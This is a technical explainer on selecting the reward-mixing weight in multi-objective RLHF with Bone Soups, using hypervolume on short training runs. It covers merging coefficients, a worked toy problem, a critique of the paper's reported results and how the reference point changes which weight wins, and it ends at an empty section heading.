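# Choosing the trade-off weight in multi-objective RLHF by hypervolume on a small validation set

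## What the trade-off weight does in training on several rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In multi-objective RLHF, the developer trains on several kinds of judgement at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy, and has to decide how much each counts. The developer sets this with a number called the trade-off weight, often chosen by trying several values. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try a few values in short training runs and keep the one whose results score best on a measure called hypervolume.

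### Reward models, policy training and the KL penalty

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, usually by asking annotators which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, now called the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

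Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, gives the usual loss for the reward model as

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer the annotator preferred, y⁻ the other answer, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above its rival's. Only the difference between the two scores enters it, so a reward has no natural zero, and two reward models fitted to different data need not share a scale either.

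A reward model approximates human judgement imperfectly. If the developer maximises only its score, the policy may drift towards answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, often the fine-tuned model from the first step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as the expected reward minus a constant times the KL divergence between policy and reference. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

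### Several rewards in one number

A developer could train a single reward model on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness together and so avoid the weight altogether. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares such a mixed model with models trained on one quality each, and finds that it does not consistently come close to them. The common practice is to keep the rewards separate and combine their scores, which is known as scalarisation. With rewards r₁ to rₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that are non-negative and sum to one, the policy π maximises

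J(π) = E[Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)] − η KL(π ‖ π₀),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. A sum is not the only possible combination. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safety training that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A fully helpful and plainly unsafe answer then earns nothing, whereas an equally weighted sum would give it half marks.

The effect of changing w is easiest to see for a single prompt. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026), which presents a method for spacing weights, gives the exact solution for that case. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(Σ wᵢ rᵢ / η) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer a risky question in full or to refuse, and the full answer scores 1 point higher than the refusal on helpfulness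 but 2 points lower on harmlessness. With weight w on helpfulness, the full answer's net advantage is w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2. If η = 0.1, the policy gives the full answer with probability 0.7% at w = 0.5, 12% at w = 0.6, 73% at w = 0.7 and 98% at w = 0.8, so nearly all of the change happens between 0.5 and 0.8. Doubling the scale of the helpfulness reward would move the point where the two answers are equally likely from w = 0.67 to w = 0.5, so the same weight can have different effects with different reward models.

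Real models show a milder version of this. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which applies such weights without a reward model, includes example answers to a request for a sexually explicit scene. The model refuses in one sentence when the weight on harmlessness is 0.8, and when the weight is 0.5 it still refuses but offers to help with a romantic scene instead. On a harmless question about mending a relationship, the two settings give the same advice (apologise, listen, take responsibility) in a different tone.

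Developers can rarely predict such effects from the trade-off weights. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, point out that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may produce unintended behaviour even for a user who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness. In one of their comparisons, equal weights on two rewards gave nearly the same answer as putting all the weight on one of them, while weights of 0.70 and 0.30 gave an answer unlike the one at either extreme.

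Giving an objective more weight does not always improve it. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) varies the coefficient on helpfulness from zero to infinity and reports that too large a value reduces useful content as well as safety. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models on accuracy, conciseness and clarity in mathematics. On a small Qwen2.5 model, nearly all of the nine existing methods they tried for combining objectives improved conciseness and clarity while accuracy fell. On a small Qwen3 model, only the plain weighted sum produced this pattern.

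Their explanation is that a small training step raises an objective if, across the policy's current answers, the score on that objective correlates positively with the combined score. When the combined score is a weighted sum, its covariance with objective m is Σ wⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ). An easy objective with a large weight and a negative correlation with m can make this sum negative, and then m gets worse even though its own weight is positive.

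### Dominance and the front

No single number determines which mixture of qualities is best, so we first compare models by Pareto dominance, a weaker relation than a full ranking. One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of measured results that no other measured result dominates. The five models below are invented. The last three columns give their weighted sums for three values of w, the weight on helpfulness.

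| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

B is better than E on both qualities, so it dominates E, and there is no reason to choose E if only these two qualities matter. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, and these four models make up the front. Switching between any two of them improves one quality and worsens the other.

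### Why a weighted sum reaches only part of a front

B is on the front, but no weight gives it the highest weighted sum. A has the highest sum up to w = 0.45, C from there to 0.6, and D beyond that. B is the right choice for a developer who wants as much helpfulness as possible with harmlessness of at least 5, but a search over weights would never return it.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the limit geometrically. On a plot of the models with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and w sets its tilt. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards to the last model it touches. That model always lies on the convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. At helpfulness 4, the straight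 edge from A to C is at harmlessness 6.5. B has a harmlessness of only 5 there, so it lies inside the hull and is never the last model the line touches, whatever the value of w.

Other scoring rules can reach it. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes the Tchebyshev rule, which compares models by their largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable value on each objective. With weights of 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.55 on harmlessness, B has the smallest of these shortfalls among the five models, so the rule selects B.

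How often this limit matters in language-model training is less clear. Lu and colleagues treat it as a serious defect of fixed weights, because rewards depend on a network's parameters in a highly non-linear way. Jiang and colleagues prove, however, that in an idealised version of the KL-penalised problem, every point on the front can be reached with some weight. The intuition is that a policy can mix behaviours. One that answers like A half the time and like C the other half earns average rewards of 4 and 6.5, which dominates B. If the policy can take any probabilities, such mixtures fill the dents. Non-linearity does not by itself contradict this, since the proof concerns the rewards a policy can attain, not how training reaches them. But the proof does not cover a handful of real networks trained for a limited number of steps, and a front drawn through their measured results can easily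 have dents.

### A weight that picks a point and a weight that moves the front

"Trade-off weight" can mean two different numbers. The preference weight μ is the weight that a user or developer puts on each objective, and it selects one point on a front. When a developer trains one model on a weighted sum of rewards, w is the preference weight, and each value of w gives one model with one pair of scores. The reward-mixing weight β is used in methods that train several base models and combine them afterwards. It is the main reward's share of the mixture that each base model trains on. The developer fixes β before training, and changing it changes every point that users can later reach.

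Rewarded Soups, an earlier method, trains one model per reward and averages their parameters according to μ, so a user can change μ after training with very little computation. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues on theoretical grounds for postponing preferences in this way when objectives are uncertain, since training towards one fixed weighting reduces flexibility later. The argument is weaker when users find it burdensome to apply their own preferences. *Bone Soups* also averages parameters, but it trains each base model with weight β on its own reward and the remaining weight on the other rewards, so β = 1 gives Rewarded Soups.

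A toy problem from Xie and colleagues shows the difference. The "model" has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

Training on each reward alone gives the parameters (1, 1) and (3, −1). A user who weights the rewards equally receives the average of the two, (2, 0), which has a weighted reward of −3.5. The highest attainable weighted reward is −2.6, at (2, −0.6). With β = 0.6, the base models' parameters are about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average has a weighted reward of almost exactly −2.6.

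Other users can also do better with β = 0.6. At r₁ = −2, merging with β = 1 gives r₂ = −5, while merging with β = 0.6 can give about −4.0. But a user who cares only about r₂ does worse on both rewards with β = 0.6, getting about −9.0 on r₁ and −0.2 on r₂ instead of −8 and 0. Changing μ moves a user along the curve set by β, and neither of these two curves is better everywhere.

To choose between them, the developer needs a rule that weighs the gain in the middle against the loss at the end. Hypervolume is one such rule. It is the area (or, with more than two objectives, the volume) of objective space that a front dominates, measured from a fixed, poor result called the reference point. Hypervolume suits the choice of β because each candidate β produces a front. A candidate w for a single model produces only a point, so ranking single models by hypervolume requires the further assumption that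 the area a point dominates reflects what the developer wants from the model.

### What a comparison costs, and which prompts it uses

With either kind of weight, the developer learns what a value does by training with it. Jiang and colleagues used a model of only half a billion parameters and ran each weight as a separate job on a data-centre GPU. Kim and colleagues covered four reward dimensions with a grid of 14,911 weight vectors. That is far too many to train one by one, so they devised a search that skips most of them. Each candidate for β requires more training because it needs a base model for every objective, so three candidates and two objectives take six training runs before any merging or scoring. This makes it appealing to use short runs, which stop after a fraction of the planned steps.

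Developers compare candidate weights and choose one using a validation set of prompts kept out of training, because a model that has adapted to its training prompts can score higher on them than on new ones. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), on a method for editing trained networks, notes that even an algorithm guaranteed to find Pareto-optimal solutions in training loses that guarantee on new data. The chosen model's validation score also tends to be slightly too high, since the highest of several noisy measurements is more likely than the others to have benefited from chance. A test set, kept out of both training and selection, gives a fresh measurement of the chosen model, as long as nobody changes the weight in response to the result. Lu and colleagues measure the model on validation prompts during training, use those scores to adjust the reward, and report their results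 from the test set.

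## Training a front for each candidate weight: the Bone Soups procedure and its results

Xie and colleagues compare candidate values of the reward-mixing weight β by training a set of base models for each value and merging each set into a front. The effect of β depends strongly on the merging rule, especially for users who care about only one quality.

### Base models trained on mixtures

With n rewards, the developer trains n base models, all starting from the same fine-tuned language model. Xie and colleagues write the reward weights as a matrix B with one column per base model. The diagonal entry in each column is β, the weight on that model's main reward, and every other entry is (1 − β)/(n − 1). With three rewards and β = 0.6, the columns are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

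Choosing each column separately would mean setting six numbers for three rewards, whereas the symmetric pattern leaves only β to set. At β = 1/n all the columns are the same, so the base models differ only by chance, and B lacks the inverse that the merging step needs. Xie and colleagues keep β above 0.5, partly because base models trained very similarly merge poorly and give users less control.

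Each base model then trains to maximise its own mixture of rewards minus the usual KL penalty. Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy moves in each update.

### From preference weights to merging coefficients

Rewarded Soups uses the preference weights μ directly as merging coefficients. Doing so would give users the wrong trade-off when the base models are trained on mixtures of rewards. At β = 0.6, a user who wants only the first of two rewards would receive the first base model, which was trained with 40% of the weight on the second reward.

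Xie and colleagues instead combine the columns of B into μ by solving Bλ = μ. This gives the coefficients λ = B⁻¹μ, and the merged model has parameters Σ λᵢθᵢ. For a user who wants only the first reward, λ = (3, −2), because 3(0.6, 0.4) − 2(0.4, 0.6) = (1, 0). The combination of models should behave like a model trained on the same combination of rewards, but this isn't guaranteed for a real network, so it has to be tested.

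The pattern of B makes the solution simple. Write c for the off-diagonal entry (1 − β)/(n − 1). Then

λᵢ = (μᵢ − c) / (β − c),

and the coefficients always sum to one. A coefficient is negative whenever the user's weight on that objective is below c. The merged model then lies outside the range spanned by the base models, so merging extrapolates from them instead of averaging them.

Xie and colleagues draw each two-reward front from eleven preference weights, (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and so on up to (1, 0). At β = 0.6, only the three weights from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4) give two non-negative coefficients. The other eight give a negative coefficient, so their points on the front are extrapolations. There are six extrapolations at β = 0.7 and four at β = 0.8, while Rewarded Soups has none.

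The extrapolation still helps. When Xie and colleagues kept the mixed base models but set λ = μ, the fronts were worse than those with λ = B⁻¹μ on all three pairs of rewards, and worse than Rewarded Soups on one of them. But a linear rule may not suit every kind of model. Jia, Xie and Zhang (2026) found that plain linear merging works poorly in recommender systems, so in *RecSoup* they learn the map from preference weights to coefficients.

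Xie and colleagues also move each merged model θ away from the fine-tuned starting model θ₀, replacing it with (1 + α)θ − αθ₀. They choose α from five values between 0.1 and 0.5, again using validation data. Their final fronts therefore depend on two selected numbers, β and α.

### Selecting β

For two rewards, the selection goes as follows.

1. Take β = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 as candidates.
2. For each candidate, train the two base models for 20% of the planned steps.
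3. For each candidate, compute λ for the eleven preference weights and merge the base models eleven times.
4. Let each merged model answer the validation prompts, score the answers with both reward models, and average the scores. Each merged model is now one point.
5. Compute the hypervolume of each candidate's points and keep the β with the largest.
6. Train the base models for that β in full.

With three rewards, Xie and colleagues use 66 preference vectors spaced 0.1 apart instead of eleven.

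The Bone Soups paper describes the validation set only as "small-scale". It gives the sizes of the fine-tuning, training and test splits, but not the number of prompts used to compare the candidates or the reference point used to measure hypervolume. A reader can therefore follow the steps but cannot reproduce the numbers or tell how much the result depends on either choice.

The selection takes little compute compared with training every candidate in full. If training Rewarded Soups takes compute C, three short runs at 20% add 0.6C. Continuing the winning run instead of starting again reduces the extra compute to 0.4C. Neither figure includes step 4, in which 33 merged models answer every validation prompt.

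### Models, data and reward models

Xie and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In long-form question answering, T5-large answers questions from given passages. One reward model checks parts of sentences for relevance, another checks whole sentences for factuality, and a third checks the whole answer for completeness. Each part, sentence or answer scores +1 if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The dataset has 2,853 training examples and 500 development examples.

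The other two tasks use Llama-2 7B. In the assistant task, reward models score helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The helpfulness and harmlessness models match human choices on about 73% and 74% of test pairs, and the humour model is a classifier trained to recognise jokes. In the summary task, one reward model scores how faithful a summary is to a Reddit post, and another scores how much people would like the summary.

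Both language models were already old in 2025. Xie and colleagues report a hypervolume for each value of β only for question answering, so the evidence on choosing β comes mainly from T5-large. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Bone Soups, gives the settings for question answering. A full run has 80,000 episodes, so a short run has about 16,000, and training stops early if the KL divergence from the starting model reaches a set limit.

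### What β does in the two-parameter example

The toy problem from the previous section can be solved exactly for every user. With weight μ on r₁ and 1 − μ on r₂, setting the derivatives of the weighted reward to zero gives the best parameters:

x = 3 − 2μ and y = (5μ − 4) / (4 − 3μ).

The best x is linear in μ, so merging finds it exactly for every β. The best y rises along a curve that steepens as μ increases, from −0.71 at μ = 0.4 to −0.45 at μ = 0.6, 0 at μ = 0.8 and 1 at μ = 1. Any error from merging is therefore an error in y. The table gives y after full training and after merging.

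| | y at μ = (0.5, 0.5) | y at μ = (0.8, 0.2) | y at μ = (1, 0) | λ at μ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | −0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | |
| β = 0.6 | −0.58 | −0.19 | 0.06 | (3, −2) |
| β = 0.7 | −0.53 | −0.13 | 0.14 | (1.75, −0.75) |
| β = 0.8 | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.29 | (1.33, −0.33) |
| β = 1 (Rewarded Soups) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | (1, 0) |

A low β helps users in the middle and hurts those at the ends. With β = 0.6, the two base models are the exact optima for μ = 0.6 and μ = 0.4. The equal-weight user is halfway between them, where the curve is almost straight, so merging works very well. The user who wants only r₁ receives 3θ₁ − 2θ₂. This equals θ₁ + 2(θ₁ − θ₂), which is the first base model plus two more steps, each identical to the step from the second base model to the first. Each step raises y by 0.26. The true curve rises by 1.45 over the same distance, so the merged model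 ends up far too low.

Moving from β = 1 to β = 0.6 lowers the reward of the user who wants only r₁ by 0.87, nearly as much as it raises the equal-weight user's. A low β looks less attractive among the values that Xie and colleagues compare, because moving from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the equal-weight user's reward by only 0.06 and lowers that of the user who wants only r₁ by 0.38. Of the eleven preference weights, β = 0.6 is better than β = 0.8 at the five from 0.3 to 0.7 and worse at the other six.

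Extrapolation can also overshoot. With β = 0.6, a user who puts all the weight on r₂ gets −0.22 on that reward, while a user who puts 90% on r₂ gets −0.08 on it and also does better on r₁. The first user's model is dominated, so the front has ten points instead of eleven. Fronts from fully trained T5-large models sometimes lose points too. At β = 0.6, the front has eleven points for factuality and relevance, ten for completeness and relevance, and nine for factuality and completeness.

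### A theorem about the middle of the front

Xie and colleagues prove in *Merge and Guide* that mixing helps users in the middle in a whole class of such problems. They assume two rewards that each fall off with the squared distance from their own best parameters:

rᵢ(θ) = rᵢ(θᵢ) − kᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²,

where k₁ and k₂ are positive and different. For any β between 0.5 and 1, the Bone Soups model has a higher weighted reward than the Rewarded Soups model whenever μ, the weight on r₁, lies strictly between

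½ − ½√(2β² − 2β + 1) and ½ + ½√(2β² − 2β + 1).

The proof compares how far each merged model lies from the best parameters for that user. For Rewarded Soups, this distance is a constant times μ(1 − μ), which is zero at the two ends and largest in the middle. For Bone Soups, the distance is at most the same constant times the gap between μ(1 − μ) and β(1 − β). This gap is zero at μ = β and at μ = 1 − β, where the user receives one of the base models. Bone Soups is therefore certain to be better if μ(1 − μ) is more than half of β(1 − β).

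The guaranteed interval runs from 0.14 to 0.86 for β = 0.6, from 0.12 to 0.88 for β = 0.7, and from 0.09 to 0.91 for β = 0.8. Its length is never below 0.71, so if users' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, at least 71% of users benefit.

The theorem does not determine the best β. A higher β widens the interval but gives a smaller gain at the centre, so the best choice depends on users' preference weights. The theorem also assumes that the rewards have an especially simple shape and that training reaches the exact optimum. In the toy problem, r₂ is steeper in y than in x, but the theorem applies to y alone because x is always exact. On this problem, β = 0.6 beats Rewarded Soups at seven of the eleven preference weights, and β = 0.7 and β = 0.8 each beat it at nine.

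### Short runs compared with full training

For question answering, Xie and colleagues report hypervolumes on the validation set after the short runs and on the test set after full training. After the short runs, β = 0.6 gave the highest hypervolume for all three pairs of rewards.

| Rewards | Training | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.8 | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance | short | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | |
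| | full | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Completeness, relevance | short | 0.762 | 0.735 | 0.729 | |
| | full | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Factuality, completeness | short | 0.304 | 0.281 | 0.296 | |
| | full | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

After full training, β = 0.6 was best only for factuality and relevance. For completeness and relevance, 0.7 was better, and for factuality and completeness, 0.8 was better. Xie and colleagues describe this as a strong alignment between short and full training, but their statement that 0.6 was also best for factuality and completeness contradicts their own hypervolumes. A separate ranking in the paper also places 0.8 first and 0.6 second for this pair, so a misprint in the hypervolumes is unlikely. The version published in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2025 has the same sentence and numbers.

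The short runs thus found the best of the three candidates for one of the three combinations of rewards, which is what random guessing would achieve on average. They did better at ordering pairs of candidates. Each combination has three pairs, and the short runs put seven of the nine pairs in the same order as full training.

Choosing the wrong β made little difference here. Using 0.6 throughout, instead of the best value for each pair of rewards, would lower hypervolume by 0.03 for completeness and relevance and by 0.01 for factuality and completeness. But selecting β with short runs was also little better than picking one of the three values at random. After full training, the three candidates average 0.34, 0.86 and 0.20 for the three pairs, while β = 0.6 reached 0.35, 0.86 and 0.20. The differences may also be too small to separate from sampling error.

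The levels in the table are puzzling too. For factuality and completeness, every candidate scores higher after 20% of the training than after all of it. For example, β = 0.6 falls from 0.304 to 0.20. For factuality and relevance, the same candidate's score more than doubles, from 0.159 to 0.35. It seems more likely that the two sets of results are not comparable than that training made the models worse on one pair of rewards. Xie and colleagues may have used different reference points or reward scales, or the validation prompts may have been easier for factuality and completeness.

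Another possibility is that the short-run columns for factuality–relevance and factuality–completeness were swapped. If they are switched back, all three hypervolumes for β = 0.6 rise with full training, by 13% to 26%. The average squared distance between neighbouring points on a front, which does not depend on the reference point, also fits a swap. This distance is larger for factuality–completeness at every β after the short runs, but larger for factuality–relevance at two of the three values after full training. However, the short runs order the factuality–relevance candidates exactly as full training does, and switching the columns removes this match. Switching them back would not change the choice of β, since 0.6 won in every column, but it would reduce the number of correctly ordered pairs from seven of nine to five.

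Hypervolumes from *Merge and Guide*, the follow-up paper, also show how much the scale can matter. On the summary task, the hypervolume of Bone Soups is 84% larger than that of Rewarded Soups in the original paper (1.12 against 0.61), but 25% larger in the follow-up (2.56 against 2.05). Comparing a short-run hypervolume with a full-training one is therefore unwise unless both use the same scale and reference point.

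### Any of the three values beat Rewarded Soups

The results are stronger evidence for mixing the rewards than for any particular β. After full training, all three values of β beat Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of rewards. The advantage was 18% to 25% for factuality and relevance, and 12% to 24% for factuality and completeness. For completeness and relevance it was only 1% to 9%, so whether mixing made much difference for that pair depended on β.

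Xie and colleagues also compared β = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with Rewarded Soups and with eight matrices with random entries in a similar range. Of the twelve, β = 0.6 had the best average rank, 3.67. A random matrix tied with β = 0.7 for second place, at 4.00, and Rewarded Soups came last on every pair of rewards. However, β = 0.6 ranked only seventh for completeness and relevance, and a random matrix came first for factuality and relevance. Still, a developer who had used 0.6 for every pair would have done well.

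They then extended the question-answering experiments to three random seeds. Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups with each seed, so its advantage is unlikely to have come from one lucky run. This check is less informative about β, because they plot the results without reporting a hypervolume for each candidate. The plots do suggest that randomness in training affects the results. For factuality and completeness, the lowest plotted completeness score is about −0.2 with the second seed and about 0.4 with the third.

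Mixing may help partly because it makes training more stable. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on factuality alone, its KL divergence rose quickly and reached the limit, which ended the run early. With β = 0.6 or 0.8, the divergence rose more slowly, and the resulting model was more factual even though factuality had less weight in its reward. They suggest that several reward models together can correct one another's errors. If so, mixing can improve even the models at the ends of the front. This could not happen in the toy problem, where training on one reward always reaches that reward's optimum.

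Almost all of these scores come from the same reward models used in training. Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge answers for factuality and relevance, and it ranked Bone Soups above Rewarded Soups across the preference weights. They did not run a human evaluation.

The Bone Soups paper gives advice consistent with these results: the simplest approach is to pick any β and skip the short runs, in which case Bone Soups needs the same amount of training as Rewarded Soups. The paper also claims that its front dominates those of the other methods for any β. This is too strong, since Rewards-in-Context, which controls the model through its prompt, had a larger hypervolume on summaries.

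### When a short run misranks the candidates

A short run is a good substitute for full training if the candidates keep the same ranking as training continues, but they might not for several reasons.

Very early in training, the candidates hardly differ. If each base model takes one small gradient step of size ε from the starting model θ₀, base model i moves to θ₀ + ε Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ gⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of reward j. Merging with λ = B⁻¹μ cancels B and gives θ₀ + ε Σⱼ μⱼ gⱼ, which does not contain β. Every candidate therefore produces the same merged model, which is also the model that training directly on the user's weights would give. The merged models differ only as the gradients change during training.

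The toy problem shows how slowly this can happen. After ten gradient steps of size 0.01 from y = 0, merging for the user who wants only r₁ gives y = 0.13 with β = 0.6, 0.15 with β = 0.8 and 0.18 with β = 1. After full training, the values are 0.06, 0.29 and 1. The order is already right after ten steps, but a little noise could reverse it.

The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because the optimisers used for language models rescale their steps. After 20% of training, the best T5-large candidate's hypervolume was already 5% to 14% higher than the worst's, compared with 6% to 11% after full training. It is less clear how much of the early spread came from β and how much from chance.

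Random error has a larger effect when β is low. At the end of the front for β = 0.6, merging multiplies any random error in one base model by 3 and any error in the other by −2. If the errors are independent and equally large, the merged model's error is √13, or about 3.6, times that of one base model. For β = 0.8 the factor is about 1.4, and for the equal-weight user it is about 0.7 at every β. A second short run with another seed could therefore change the ends of the β = 0.6 front considerably. Running two seeds for each candidate would double the compute needed for the selection, but it would show whether the same candidate wins with both seeds.

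Short runs may also systematically favour low values of β. Extrapolation is most reliable while the base models are close to their common starting point, where a model's behaviour changes roughly linearly with its parameters. As training continues, the base models move apart and 3θ₁ − 2θ₂ lies further from any parameters reached in training, so the damage at the ends of a low-β front would appear late. The T5-large results fit this explanation, because the lowest candidate was always best in the short runs but a higher one was best after full training in two of the three cases, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

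Early stopping can also have the opposite effect, making a high β look better in a short run than it will after full training. A base model trained mostly on one reward, as with a high β, tends to reach the KL limit sooner. If it would stop halfway through the planned steps, a short run of 20% of those steps covers 40% of its actual training, but only 20% of the training of a more stable model with a lower β. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues report that their humour model often broke the KL limit and had to stop early, so the problem is not specific to question answering. A developer can check for it by recording the KL divergence of each short run and comparing the candidates at equal divergence as well as after equal numbers of steps.

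Rewards can also improve at different speeds. Xie and colleagues trained separate models to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. The models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour learned within a few thousand steps, but the one for faithfulness took much longer and fluctuated more. This evidence is indirect, because predicting a reward is different from training a policy to increase it. If policies behave similarly, a short run mostly measures how well a candidate does on the reward that improves quickly, and the ranking could change once the slower reward starts to improve.

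Continuing more than one candidate would guard against some of these errors. In the published question-answering results, the best β after full training was always among the top two after the short run, so a developer who continued both would have found it every time. This would have taken 2.2C of compute, compared with 1.4C for continuing only the winner and 3C for training all three in full. However, this depends on the short-run columns being labelled correctly. If they were swapped, 0.8 came last in the short run for factuality and completeness, and the developer would have dropped the best value.

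## Computing the hypervolume and fixing the reference point

To choose β, the developer reduces each candidate's front to a single number, its hypervolume. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but its result depends on the reference point. Moving that point can change which β is selected, even though every model's scores stay the same.

### The definition and the calculation for two rewards

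Let A be a set of measured results, each a list of n average rewards, and let r be the reference point. Each result a in A defines a box that stretches from r to a. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, define the hypervolume as the volume that these boxes cover together:

HV(A; r) = volume of ⋃ [r₁, a₁] × … × [rₙ, aₙ], taken over all a in A.

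Space that several boxes cover counts only once. For a single result, the hypervolume is the product of its gains over the reference point.

With two rewards, the calculation has five steps.

1. Discard every point that does not exceed the reference point on both rewards.
2. Discard every point that another point dominates.
3. Sort the remaining points by the first reward, highest first. The second reward then rises from each point to the next.
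4. For each point, multiply its gain over r₁ on the first reward by the rise in the second reward since the previous point. For the first point in the list, use the rise since r₂.
5. Add up these rectangles.

Suppose front A is a single model with scores (0.6, 0.6), and front B has two models, with scores (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). With the reference point at (0, 0), A covers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. B covers 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 with its first rectangle and adds 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.18 with its second, for a total of 0.45, so B has the larger hypervolume. With the reference point at (0.2, 0.2), A covers 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and B covers 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.13, so A has the larger hypervolume.

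Omitting step 1 can cause an error that is easy to miss. A point at (0.1, 0.1) is worse than the reference point (0.2, 0.2) on both rewards, but its two negative gains multiply to +0.01. An example from Friedrich and colleagues can be used to test the code. With the reference point at (0.5, 0.25), the points (2, 1), (1.6, 1.4) and (1, 2) have a hypervolume of 1.865, which is the sum of three rectangles with areas 1.125, 0.44 and 0.3.

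The definition above assumes that higher scores are better, but the alignment paper *UniARM* (2026) gives the formula for quantities that should be low, with the reference point above the measured points. Developers therefore need to check which convention their code uses and, if it matches *UniARM*'s, reverse the sign of every reward and of the reference point. If the code assumes that higher is better, they need to reverse the sign only for objectives that should be low, such as the response length that Lu and colleagues report as their measure of conciseness, and for the matching coordinates of the reference point.

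### More than two rewards

With three rewards, a program can cut the volume into slabs. It sorts the points by the third reward, and each gap between neighbouring values, starting from r₃, gives one slab. For each slab, it computes the two-reward area of all the points whose third reward is at least the gap's upper value, then multiplies this area by the gap's height.

According to Friedrich and colleagues, the time to compute the hypervolume of n points grows as n log n with up to three rewards, and as n^((d−1)/2) log n with d = 4, 5 or 6 rewards. No exact algorithm can run in polynomial time in the number of rewards unless P = NP, so programs that handle many rewards often estimate the hypervolume by random sampling.

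The hypervolume takes negligible time to compute for these fronts. The number of models to score is a bigger problem. With preference weights spaced 0.1 apart, the grid grows from 66 merged models for three rewards to 286 for four and 1,001 for five.

### Why moving the reference point can change the winner

If r₁ falls slightly, the covered area gains a thin strip. The height of this strip is the distance from r₂ up to the front's best score on the second reward. The same holds for r₂ and the best score on the first reward. With M₁ and M₂ for the best scores on the two rewards, this gives

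HV(r) = K − r₁M₂ − r₂M₁ + r₁r₂,

where K does not depend on the reference point. The formula holds as long as no point on the front is worse than the reference point on either reward.

For A, both best scores are 0.6 and K is 0.36. For B, both best scores are 0.9 and K is 0.45. The last term is the same for both fronts, so B's hypervolume minus A's is 0.09 − 0.3(r₁ + r₂). B has the larger hypervolume if r₁ + r₂ is less than 0.3, and A does if it is more.

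A reference point far below the fronts favours the front with the higher maximum scores on the individual rewards, which usually come from the models at its ends. If two fronts have the same maximum score on each reward, moving the reference point does not change their difference in hypervolume, as long as it stays below both fronts.

The choice of β is sensitive to this because a low β tends to help the middle of the front at the expense of the ends. The two-parameter toy problem from the previous sections, with eleven preference weights, gives these hypervolumes:

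| Reference point | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 | β = 1 (Rewarded Soups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−6, −6) | 16.6 | 16.2 | 13.4 |
| (−10, −20) | 166.7 | 170.3 | 167.4 |

With the reference point at (−6, −6), β = 0.6 ranks first by hypervolume. This point excludes every model that scores below −6 on either reward, which removes the ends of all three fronts. Moving the reference point to (−10, −20) includes the ends in the hypervolume, and β = 0.6 then ranks last.

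Xie and colleagues give no reference point, so readers cannot check whether β = 0.6 would still have come out best in their short-run comparisons if the reference point had been more distant.

### How alignment papers set the reference point

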